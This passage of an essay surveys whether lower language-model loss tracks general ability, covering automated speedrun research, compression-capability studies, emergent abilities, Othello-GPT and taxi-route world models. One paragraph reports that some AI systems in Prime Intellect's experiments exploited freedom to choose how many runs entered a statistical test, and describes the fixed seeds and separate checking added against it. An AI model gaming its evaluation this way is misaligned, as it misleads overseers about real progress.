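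Even for small models, the estimates differ considerably. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the experiments on individual innovations imply only a 2.9-fold gain. The post suggests that some speedrun techniques may be too specialised, but also that the experiments probably left out some innovations. Parker Whitfill, whose analysis METR mentions, gets a similar annual rate for arithmetic operations but finds that training on the same hardware has become 707 times as fast since 2019. That speedup comes from faster processing as well as fewer operations. The measured gain from engineering therefore depends on the size of the model and on whether one counts operations, time or money.

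### AI systems working on training code

A precise target also lets AI systems do some of this work, since they can change a program, run it, check the result and try again. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether AI systems could reproduce 19 known speedrun improvements, giving them the previous record's program each time. The systems struggled even with detailed hints.

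Performance on such tasks has since improved quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported results from a test the company gives each new Claude model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

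Anthropic ran this test on its own models, and it warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. A 52-fold speed-up here doesn't mean the company can train its commercial models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all had the same task. People chose the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

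The speedrun provides evidence from outside the large AI companies. METR found four records up to March 2026 that credit an AI system alongside a person, and judged that none was a deep innovation. It also said that recent human records looked much the same, and that nobody outside the teams knows how much the people guided the work or how many attempts failed. But one system, Station, discovered that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had overlooked for months.

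*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes more of the process. The company used a version of the contest in which only the optimiser and related settings can change, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Two systems, Codex and Claude Code, carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. People intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but also to correct broken rules, redirect a system that had become stuck on one method or restart one that had stopped.

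The systems relied heavily on techniques that people were publishing during the contest. In a separate trial, Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither system beat the starting program. The company noticed that the systems often rejected a new optimiser without adjusting its basic settings, so they may have discarded some good ideas.

In a larger experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect removed internet access and ran 18 models on the same task, in 153 runs lasting up to about eight days. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human entry reportedly needed 2,600. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap. Most models found similar ideas, but the weaker ones often discarded an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated uncertain tests and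 returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together.

People still had to design the task so that a lower number meant real progress. In earlier experiments, some systems had exploited being able to choose how many runs to include in the statistical test. Prime Intellect therefore fixed eight random starting points that the systems could not alter, required an average loss slightly below 3.28, and checked each claim with a separate program.

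Automated systems have also beaten the records in some of these contests. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the company's system reduced the main speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. In a related task with a fixed amount of computation, it lowered the loss on unseen text from 0.937 to 0.911 bits per byte. Recursive estimates that this is equivalent to reaching the earlier loss 1.3 times as fast.

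These results are strong evidence that AI systems can do much of the trial and error once people have specified the loss, the data and the rules. The evidence that they can find another advance as important as the transformer is much weaker. None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions used techniques similar to those in published papers. Even without internet access, the models could have learned these techniques in pretraining. The contests also favour changes that help a small model within minutes, whereas the transformer's advantage over LSTMs becomes large only in much bigger training runs.

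## Whether a lower loss means more ability

Lowering the loss brings general intelligence closer only if better predictors are also more able in other ways. One of Tyler's critics on LessWrong doubted that they are, arguing that a program with a very detailed model of the patterns of English would compress a textbook almost as well as one that also understood the subject. Improving the first kind of program would then raise the compression score without making progress toward general intelligence. Tyler replied that a general compressor has to handle more than text, and that if a machine used its compressor to predict the results of its actions, better compression would make it more intelligent. His reply doesn't settle how much of the score depends on understanding.

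### Easy bits and hard bits

Here is an invented passage: "Marta bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls for the village fair. By noon she has sold 95 of them, and her brother drops a full tray in the mud. She gives the rest to the school, which receives 61 rolls." Most of it is wording or facts that nobody could work out in advance, such as the number of trays. Only the last number requires reasoning. The 14 trays held 168 rolls, and subtracting the 95 sold and the 12 dropped leaves 61.

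The losses in this table are also invented.

| Model | Everything except the answer (bits) | The answer, 61 (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good English, guesses the number | 200 | 6.0 | 206.0 |
| B: same English, does the sum | 200 | 0.1 | 200.1 |
| C: 3% better English, guesses the number | 194 | 6.0 | 200.0 |

Model B gives the right answer a probability of 93%, while A and C give it a probability of only 1 in 64, but C has the lowest loss. Learning to do the sum lowers the total loss by only 2.9%, about as much as the Chinchilla formula predicts from ten times the computation. If only one passage in a hundred contained a sum, the improvement would shrink to 0.03%.

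Ward A, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a sentence containing "Nairobi, the capital of". To a reader, the next word is the important piece of knowledge, and people build tests out of such words. But log loss gives a bit saved on that word the same weight as a bit saved on predicting "capital" after "the".

The best reply to the critic is that once a model predicts the wording as well as anyone could, it can lower its loss further only by learning to do things like Marta's sum. But the loss doesn't show when a model has reached that point.

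The probability that a model answers a question correctly depends on its loss on the answer, given the question. The average loss over a large body of text is a good guide to ability only if the loss on answers falls with it, and researchers have to test that by experiment.

### Comparing compressors and language models

In 1999, Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* reported an early experiment with seven compression programs. He damaged a Thomas Hardy novel by swapping letters within words, swapping words, or swapping phrases. The swaps were reversible and left the file the same size, so a program that made no use of spelling, grammar or meaning should have compressed the damaged text equally well. The programs that compressed the original best made more use of grammar and meaning. This is only weak evidence of understanding, because swapping phrases also breaks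 up familiar strings of words where the phrases meet.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, made a much broader comparison of 31 publicly available language models with up to 72 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on about 100 million characters each of web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They then gave the models 12 standard tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

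The average loss and the average test score had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a falling straight line. The best-fitting straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The table shows some of the mathematics results. GSM8K is a set of school word problems like the one about Marta's rolls.

| Model | Loss on mathematics papers (bits per character) | GSM8K problems solved (%) |
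|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.541 | 3.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.500 | 13.7 |
| Yi-6B | 0.483 | 31.1 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.482 | 23.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.429 | 50.4 |
| Yi-34B | 0.421 | 61.4 |
| Llemma-34B | 0.416 | 46.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.394 | 53.4 |

From the smallest to the largest Llama-2 model, the loss falls by 14% and the share of problems solved rises from 13.7% to 50.4%. A modest change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability, as the critic's argument suggests, but ability still rises as the loss falls. The loss is much less useful for ranking models with similar losses. Yi-34B's share of problems solved is 15 percentage points higher than Llemma-34B's, although its loss is also slightly higher.

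The tests may explain some of these discrepancies. Huang and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's Qwen models had been trained on the training questions for two of the mathematics tests, and on some of the actual test questions from one of them. All three Qwen models scored higher than their loss predicted. The team left them out of the mathematics correlation, which is reasonable but also makes the fit look better. Tyler could use this to argue for his score, because developers can train a model on a published test, while people write new text every day.

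The result gives less support to using a single score for all abilities. Loss on web pages predicted mathematical ability much less well than loss on mathematics papers did, and loss on code predicted general knowledge poorly. Somebody therefore has to choose suitable text for each ability, as they would have to choose the mixture of text for a general compression test.

A correlation across models also doesn't show that lowering the loss improves ability. Larger models with more training tend to be better at everything, so their loss and test scores improve together. A change that only helped a model predict the layout of web pages would lower its loss without helping it solve GSM8K problems.

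In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the programming comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation on the original tests. Those tests only covered completing Python programs, and some developers had added practice questions and answers to their pretraining data. Xuyang and colleagues therefore assembled a wider set of tests that added other programming languages and included explaining and repairing code. They also briefly trained each model on up to 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers. On one test, a model gave 136 empty answers before this training and only one afterwards, so its low score had been partly due to the format of its answers rather than a lack of programming knowledge.

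With these changes, the correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was now between the loss and the *logarithm* of the score. On this curve, if one reduction in loss doubles the score from 10% to 20%, the next equal reduction doubles it again to 40%. The curve must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100%. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. The fit was clearly worse for each type of task on its own, so the loss predicts a broad average better than any particular skill.

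Neither study included the largest commercial models. Both measured loss before the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Huang and colleagues point out that a model tuned to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well, so its loss on web pages would not be a fair measure of its ability.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating the performance of smaller models would not be enough to predict such an ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and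 tested them on 12 tasks at regular intervals during training.

Models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss, so a small model after long training could match a large one after short training. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, because the training text, tokens and design were the same. It suggests that, under these conditions, size and training data improve ability mainly by lowering the loss.

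On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. Above that loss, they chose the right one of four answers on the English exam about 25% of the time.

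Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is correct only if all ten of its tokens are. If the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 50% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 35%. The ability then seems to appear suddenly, even though the model has been improving steadily. Du and colleagues checked this on the exam questions by measuring the probability the models gave to the correct choice. That probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

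The threshold makes the loss less useful for planning. A developer whose model had reached a loss of 2.5 could see that its predictions had improved, but couldn't tell from the loss that it would start to answer exam questions at 2.2. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues also caution that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

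Marta's rolls illustrate one possible reason for the flat stretch. A model can lower its average loss for a long time by improving its wording, while its loss on the answers hardly changes. Du and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can already fit one pattern in its data, such as addition, while it still fits the whole collection poorly. Abilities can then appear at different points in training even though the average loss falls smoothly.

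### Equal loss, unequal ability

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with the same loss but different abilities. To know the lowest possible loss, they generated artificial text from sources whose exact probabilities they could calculate, such as a set of random grammar rules and a language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They trained networks with 2 million to 730 million parameters, mostly to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. They then trained each network, or a simple classifier attached to it, on a further task, such as identifying the grammatical role of part of a sentence.

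The networks continued to improve on these tasks after their loss had stopped falling. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues designed a training method that made a network worse at the further tasks without changing its loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness. A network is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. Among networks with the same loss, the flatter ones usually did better on the further tasks. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training tends to move towards flatter regions once the loss is as low as it can be. This would explain why longer training helped even after the loss had stopped falling.

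An imaginary model that looks up the exact probability of every token would have the lowest possible loss. But in one study, a simple classifier did better using the internal values of a trained network than using these perfect probabilities. A network can therefore be a better starting point for learning something new than another predictor with an equally low loss.

These results seem to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that models with equal loss were equally able. They reply that the theory behind Liu's findings applies only near the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are still far from it. Du and colleagues also tested their models by prompting them, without further training. Two models that gave identical probabilities after every possible prompt would answer the same way, apart from chance. So the lookup table can be worse only in uses that go beyond its predictions,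 such as further training.

But models with the same average loss can give different probabilities. Models B and C in the rolls example have almost the same total, and only one of them can do the sum. Liu and colleagues mention another study in which larger models learned better from examples in their prompts than smaller ones with a similar loss. Du and colleagues may have found such close agreement because they trained all their models on the same text in much the same way, which would tend to give them the same strengths at the same loss. A developer who changes the data or the training method can't assume that models with the same loss will have the same strengths.

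### People are worse at predicting the next token

Shannon's subject guessed the next letter, which is much easier than guessing the next token because the last letters of a word are often obvious from the first few. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models at guessing tokens. Sixty people read random passages from web pages and made 18,530 guesses in total, learning the correct token after each one.

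On average, people were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every human player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven players who made more than 500 guesses got between 26% and 32% right. The gap was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so part of it may have come from the odd way models divide up text, or from their knowledge of how common rare names are.

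Single guesses don't measure log loss. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but they can compare two of them. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the correct token, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)],

where the sum runs over all tokens, including y. For example, if there were only two alternatives to y, and the person thought them half and a quarter as likely, the sum would be 1.75 and h(y) would be 57%.

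In a second experiment, the researchers showed people the correct token alongside one produced by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used 1,640 such comparisons to estimate people's log loss, which was again worse than that of small language models. The estimate is rough, because players could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing. Overconfident wrong answers raise log loss sharply, so part of the human loss probably came from difficulty with probabilities rather than a poor grasp of the text.

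GPT-2 scored better than people at prediction even though it wrote much less coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. A writer can complete "The mayor's name is" with any name, for example, but a predictor does better if it knows how common thousands of surnames are.

### A machine can match people's score without matching people

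Mahoney proposed in 1999 that a program should count as artificially intelligent if it compressed English to 1.3 bits per character or less, because that was the best figure from experiments with people. The best program he tested needed 1.87 bits. His main argument was that a perfect model of human conversation would be indistinguishable from a person, and so would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging messages with them.

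The argument is sound for a perfect model, but it doesn't justify the threshold. A machine can reach the same average as people by being better at the easy bits and worse at the hard ones. Falcon-7B needed only 0.65 bits per character on the web pages that Huang and colleagues used, half of Mahoney's threshold, yet it solved fewer than 4% of the GSM8K problems. (The comparison is approximate, since Mahoney's figure was for text reduced to 27 symbols.)

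Ward A draws the opposite conclusion, that by an objective measure GPT-4 is arguably far more intelligent than people, and that ordinary tests underestimate the models because they cover only the few tokens people care about most. This view is consistent, but by the same standard a small GPT-2 was already more intelligent than a person in 2019. Most people who want to build general intelligence want a machine that can solve problems and carry out plans, and GPT-2 did neither well. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly note that a model can beat people at predicting tokens and still plan badly, and that its advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge.

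Another objection is that the contest was unfair because the models had read far more text than any person. One critic of the study argued that people would win easily if the models had to learn from the same data as a human being. This may well be true, but the study tested how well people and models predict text, not how well they learn from a given amount of it. A person can learn more from the same data and still predict web pages less accurately than a model that has read far more.

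The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues tested were probably all better than people at predicting web text, and those with a lower loss still tended to do better on the tests. The prediction score therefore remained useful after models passed people on it, but it was a mistake to treat the human score as the point at which a machine would match people in general.

A different score could count only the tokens that require reasoning, such as the 61 in the passage about Marta's rolls. People would probably have beaten GPT-2 easily on that score. But somebody would have to choose the tokens, and the result would be much like an ordinary test, which developers could train their models to pass.

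## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of what produced the data

A predictor that reaches Marta's 61 rolls by reasoning has, in some sense, kept track of the rolls. Several writers argue more generally that because the words of a text depend on people, objects and events, anything that predicts the words well enough must contain a working model of those things. The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Researchers have tested whether it also applies to a good but imperfect one by training models on board games and taxi routes, where they know exactly what produced the data.

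### Answering as a person would

Mahoney starts from speech recognition. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so a computer needs to know which one people are more likely to say. If x is the recording and s a possible sentence, Bayes' rule gives

P(s|x) = P(x|s) · P(s) / P(x).

The factor P(x|s) measures how well the sentence fits the sound, and P(s) comes from a language model. The same formula applies to translation and reading printed text, so a better language model helps with all of them.

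The language model is enough for conversation. After a question q, the probability of the answer a is P(qa)/P(q), and a machine that chooses its answers with these probabilities answers as people do. If it has said that it has no brothers, it is very unlikely to reply "my brother Tom", because people rarely contradict themselves like that. Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant have the same model P. He argues that dropping this assumption makes the test easier for the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will attribute small oddities to normal variation.

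We can calculate how much error this argument tolerates. Suppose a judge talks to one contestant, equally likely to be a person or the machine. Suppose also that the machine's total log loss on a person's replies is, on average, D bits above the lowest possible. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the chance that the judge identifies the contestant correctly is at most

1/2 + 1/2 · √(D · ln 2 / 2).

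To guarantee that no possible judge is right more than 60% of the time, D must be no more than about 0.115 bits for the whole conversation. By the corrected scaling formula, Chinchilla's loss is 0.225 bits *per token* above the lowest that its kind of model could reach. If the excess is similar in conversation, it adds up to about 113 bits over 500 tokens of replies, about a thousand times the limit. The machine might still fool a human judge, since people overlook most small differences in probability, but this is no longer guaranteed and depends on which errors it makes.

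Mahoney left open whether a machine could learn such a model from text alone. Most people learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person can learn it by being told. He thought words could teach anything a conversation can test, which leaves out skills like swimming that words can't teach.

### Following the story

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the broader claim that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", as Yudkowsky (2023) paraphrases him in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. The usual example is a detective novel that ends with "the murderer is" and a name. To give the right name a high probability, a predictor apparently has to work out from the clues who did it.

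A model trained to predict the text of a detective novel improves its score very little by solving the murder. If the six suspects are equally likely, guessing the murderer's name adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, to the model's loss. Its loss on the whole novel might be half a million bits, so solving the murder would improve the score by about 0.0005%. The model may also be able to gain most of that improvement without understanding the clues. If authors tend to choose the suspect who seemed most harmless in the first chapter, a model that has learned this habit might give the right name a probability of one half, which would save 1.6 of the 2.6 bits. A model can predict very well without saving the remaining bit, though a perfect predictor would have to save it too.

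Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, adds that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone posts the hash of a password, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the password. Anyone with a computer can write that line, but predicting the password requires reversing the hash. Similarly, a predictor of a scientific paper has to anticipate experimental results that the scientists only had to report. A person making up nonsense words needs no skill to say "mongo", but a listener would need an extraordinary understanding of the speaker to give that word a 20% chance beforehand.

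Similarly, a model that predicts where a writer will make mistakes is not necessarily prone to the same mistakes, just as an actor who plays a bad chess player may be good at chess.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could never become more able than the people who wrote it. His examples refute that argument, because better prediction continues to lower the loss well beyond the human level. Some readers thought he was claiming more, because he had written that the task of these models is harder than "being an actual human". One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that brains make predictions too, and that predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as unlimited a task as predicting the internet. Yudkowsky agreed and said that he had not meant to compare the two tasks in that way.

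One commenter raised the more serious objection that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would reward. Another saw no reason to believe that current designs could predict that well with realistic amounts of data and computing power. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, for example, training failed to find a simple method that would have lowered the loss.

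### Nearly perfect predictions without a model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, precisely define the difference between perfect and good prediction. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. A model recovers such a world if the sequences it can produce are exactly those the rules allow. They prove that a model does this if and only if, after every legal sequence, the next moves it can produce are exactly the legal ones.

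So perfect prediction of single moves is enough, but nearly perfect prediction isn't, as they show with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. But a column only becomes illegal once it is full, so on a grid with 1,000 rows this predictor picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, its log loss is also the lowest possible until the first column fills up. You can't tell from either measure that the predictor ignores the board.

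### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked inside a trained network for a model of what produced its data. They used the game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square. The team trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a disc can be placed. They didn't give it the rules or any information about which squares are next to each other.

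After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93% before training. It could not simply have memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal values partway through a game to identify each square as black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when trained on an untrained network's values, so the probe could not have been working out the board by itself.

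A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test for this, the team adjusted the network's internal values until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square. If the network relied on this information, its predictions would then fit the altered board, and they almost always did. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, which the network cannot have seen in training.

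Li and colleagues could read the board from the network's internal values only with probes that were small neural networks. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of those values, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes work too, and simple vector arithmetic on the internal values is enough to control the network's moves. A probe may therefore fail even when the network holds the information, because researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

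Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models of different designs and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board in similar ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the original result a compelling example of a model that keeps track of a changing world. The result is strong evidence that training on prediction alone *can* produce such a model. But Othello is a tiny world with fixed rules, and the training games were random and plentiful. When Li and colleagues trained another network on about 110,000 championship games, its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time, and the best probe got about 9% of squares wrong.

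### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues applied stricter tests to three transformers trained on taxi routes. They used real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The first model learned from the shortest routes, the second from the shortest routes after distances were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and the third from random wandering.

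All three models did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. Probes could usually recover the taxi's current location from the models' internal values.

The stricter tests rely on the fact that which directions are legal from then on depends only on the taxi's location and destination. In the first test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. It accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. In the second test, the routes lead to different places, and the model should identify the continuations that are legal from only one of them. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.

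| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Location found by probe | Same place recognised | Different places told apart | Valid routes when half the turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 97% |

(The figures of 100% are rounded, since every model made some errors.)

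The last column shows a practical consequence. The team replaced some of the model's chosen turns with other legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability cut the first model's valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut them to 6%.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each model's routes. The third model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

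The first two models may have done poorly partly because they predict well. Their training routes never include a pointless turn, so an accurate predictor of those routes should give many legal turns a probability below 1%, which the second test counts against it. Good prediction doesn't explain failures on the first test, at least for the model trained on shortest routes. The best way onward depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going, so a perfect predictor of shortest routes would treat both routes to the same place alike. The third model's poor result is the hardest to explain this way, because its random training routes covered far more of the legal turns and it still failed the first test half the time.

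The detours put a model in situations that are rare in its training data. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described a similar problem with ChatGPT and chess. ChatGPT wrongly wrote that a queen had been captured, then continued as if this were true, which the commenter attributed to chess books not containing that kind of mistake. Another commenter replied that people also make such mistakes, then notice and correct them, and that a model could do the same if it worked in several steps.

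Retesting the two Othello networks gave the same pattern. The one trained on random games passed both tests and played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings led to the same board, and detours made it fail immediately. The two networks had scored about equally on the older tests. Random games reveal more about the rules than expert games do, even though expert games are better examples of how to play. A developer who wants a predictor to learn how a world works may therefore need data that most people would consider worse.

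Vafa and colleagues also gave eight commercial and open language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted different further statements after each, and it scored 0.21 on the first test. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may score differently. The result shows that a model can answer the usual questions perfectly without keeping a consistent account of what is possible.

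### Whether learning carries over to other data

A model of a world should also be useful outside the data it was trained on. Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compresses photographs well, but it could save a lot of space just by using the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Its success therefore isn't good evidence that it learned from text what photographs show. It may instead have transferred a general ability to find patterns in whatever data it is given, which would still be valuable for a universal predictor.

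The taxi models failed at a much smaller transfer, from ordinary trips to trips with detours in the same city. So a predictor can have broadly useful skills without an accurate model of the world it was trained on.

### Tests on generated sequences

Another way to separate understanding from familiarity is to generate new sequences from known rules. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, asked language models for a formula that reproduces each of 100 short binary sequences. They scored the answers with

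φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers that reproduce the sequence with a real formula, ρ₂ the share that only list the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ the share that only print the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the formulas are simpler than the sequences they produce. A model that only prints the sequence can therefore score at most 0.01.

GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, at 0.042, entirely by listing positions. GPT-4o mini printed every sequence and scored 0.008. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and several other newer models got every answer wrong and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning, and that AI can progress further only if it is combined with symbolic methods, which search for explicit programs.

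The experiment doesn't support such strong conclusions. The team's own method got the perfect score of 1. It estimates the complexity of a short string by running a huge number of small programs and counting how often they print it, and it breaks longer strings into blocks. The scores also use this method to measure simplicity, and the paper acknowledges that the method excels "by design". The comparison therefore can't show that it is better than a language model at anything else.

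Many short sequences also have no description much shorter than themselves, as the counting argument about compressed files shows. Printing such a sequence is the best possible answer, but the test counts it as a failure to understand. In a related experiment, the team asked ChatGPT to write code that produced a given sequence, and counted printed answers as a lack of comprehension. The prompt didn't ask for a short program, so printing the sequence was a good answer.

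The zeros are the strangest result, because copying out a short string is much easier than most of what GPT-5 can do, and weaker models managed it every time. A problem with how the answers were formatted or scored is a more likely explanation than a loss of ability. Xuyang and colleagues traced a low programming score partly to the same kind of problem.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also tested language models on sequences of whole numbers. The models did much better on these, but the team left those results out of the main score because it thought the models had memorised familiar sequences. That may be right, since a model can recognise the Fibonacci numbers without working out the rule. But the same result would appear if the models were good at finding rules in whole numbers and bad at finding them in strings of 0s and 1s. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing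 the models on whole-number sequences generated from unpublished rules.

The basic idea is still good, because freshly generated problems make it hard for developers to train a model on the answers. A fairer version would ask explicitly for the shortest program, accept one that just prints the sequence when nothing shorter exists, and use a measure of simplicity that didn't come from one of the methods being tested.

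### "Just a next-token predictor"

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give two philosophical replies to the common claim that language models are "just next-token predictors". The first is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and developed it for children. WD-40's makers never adjusted its formula for lubrication, so its function is still to displace water, even though many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues liken language models to Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This argument depends on post-training, so it doesn't apply to a model that has only been pretrained.

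Their second reply does apply to such a model. One system might answer questions about baseball and another give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but not about whisking eggs. To explain that, we have to describe the connections between words that each system has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the dismissive view to explaining evolution only through genes, which leaves out how genes work together in an organism. The difference in training text doesn't explain everything either, because knowing the text doesn't tell us *how* a model uses it. Li and colleagues knew every game that Othello-GPT was trained on, but they still had to look inside the network to find out that it was keeping track of the board.

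*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a language model a "next-token predictor" confuses two levels of description. At the level where a language model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next sensation, and nobody takes this to be a full account of human thought. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that a language model "just" predicts tokens, but it applies equally well to a model with a poor grasp of its subject. The taxi models were all trained to predict the next token, and only the one trained on random routes could reliably tell one place from another.

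## What it takes to turn a predictor into an agent

A predictor gives probabilities, but an agent has to choose what to do, and its choices change what happens next. Legg contrasts forecasting planetary motion, where a wrong forecast doesn't affect the planets, with playing chess, where every move changes the positions that follow. Solomonoff induction covers only passive forecasting. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends it to games and other interactive problems. AIXI shows what an agent needs in addition to an ideal predictor.

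### AIXI in one line

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k, then receives an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a reward r_k, which is a number. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The last cycle is number m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent as

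a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ 2^−ℓ(q),

where the last sum runs over every program q that would produce the observations and rewards o_1r_1 … o_mr_m in response to the actions a_1 … a_m.

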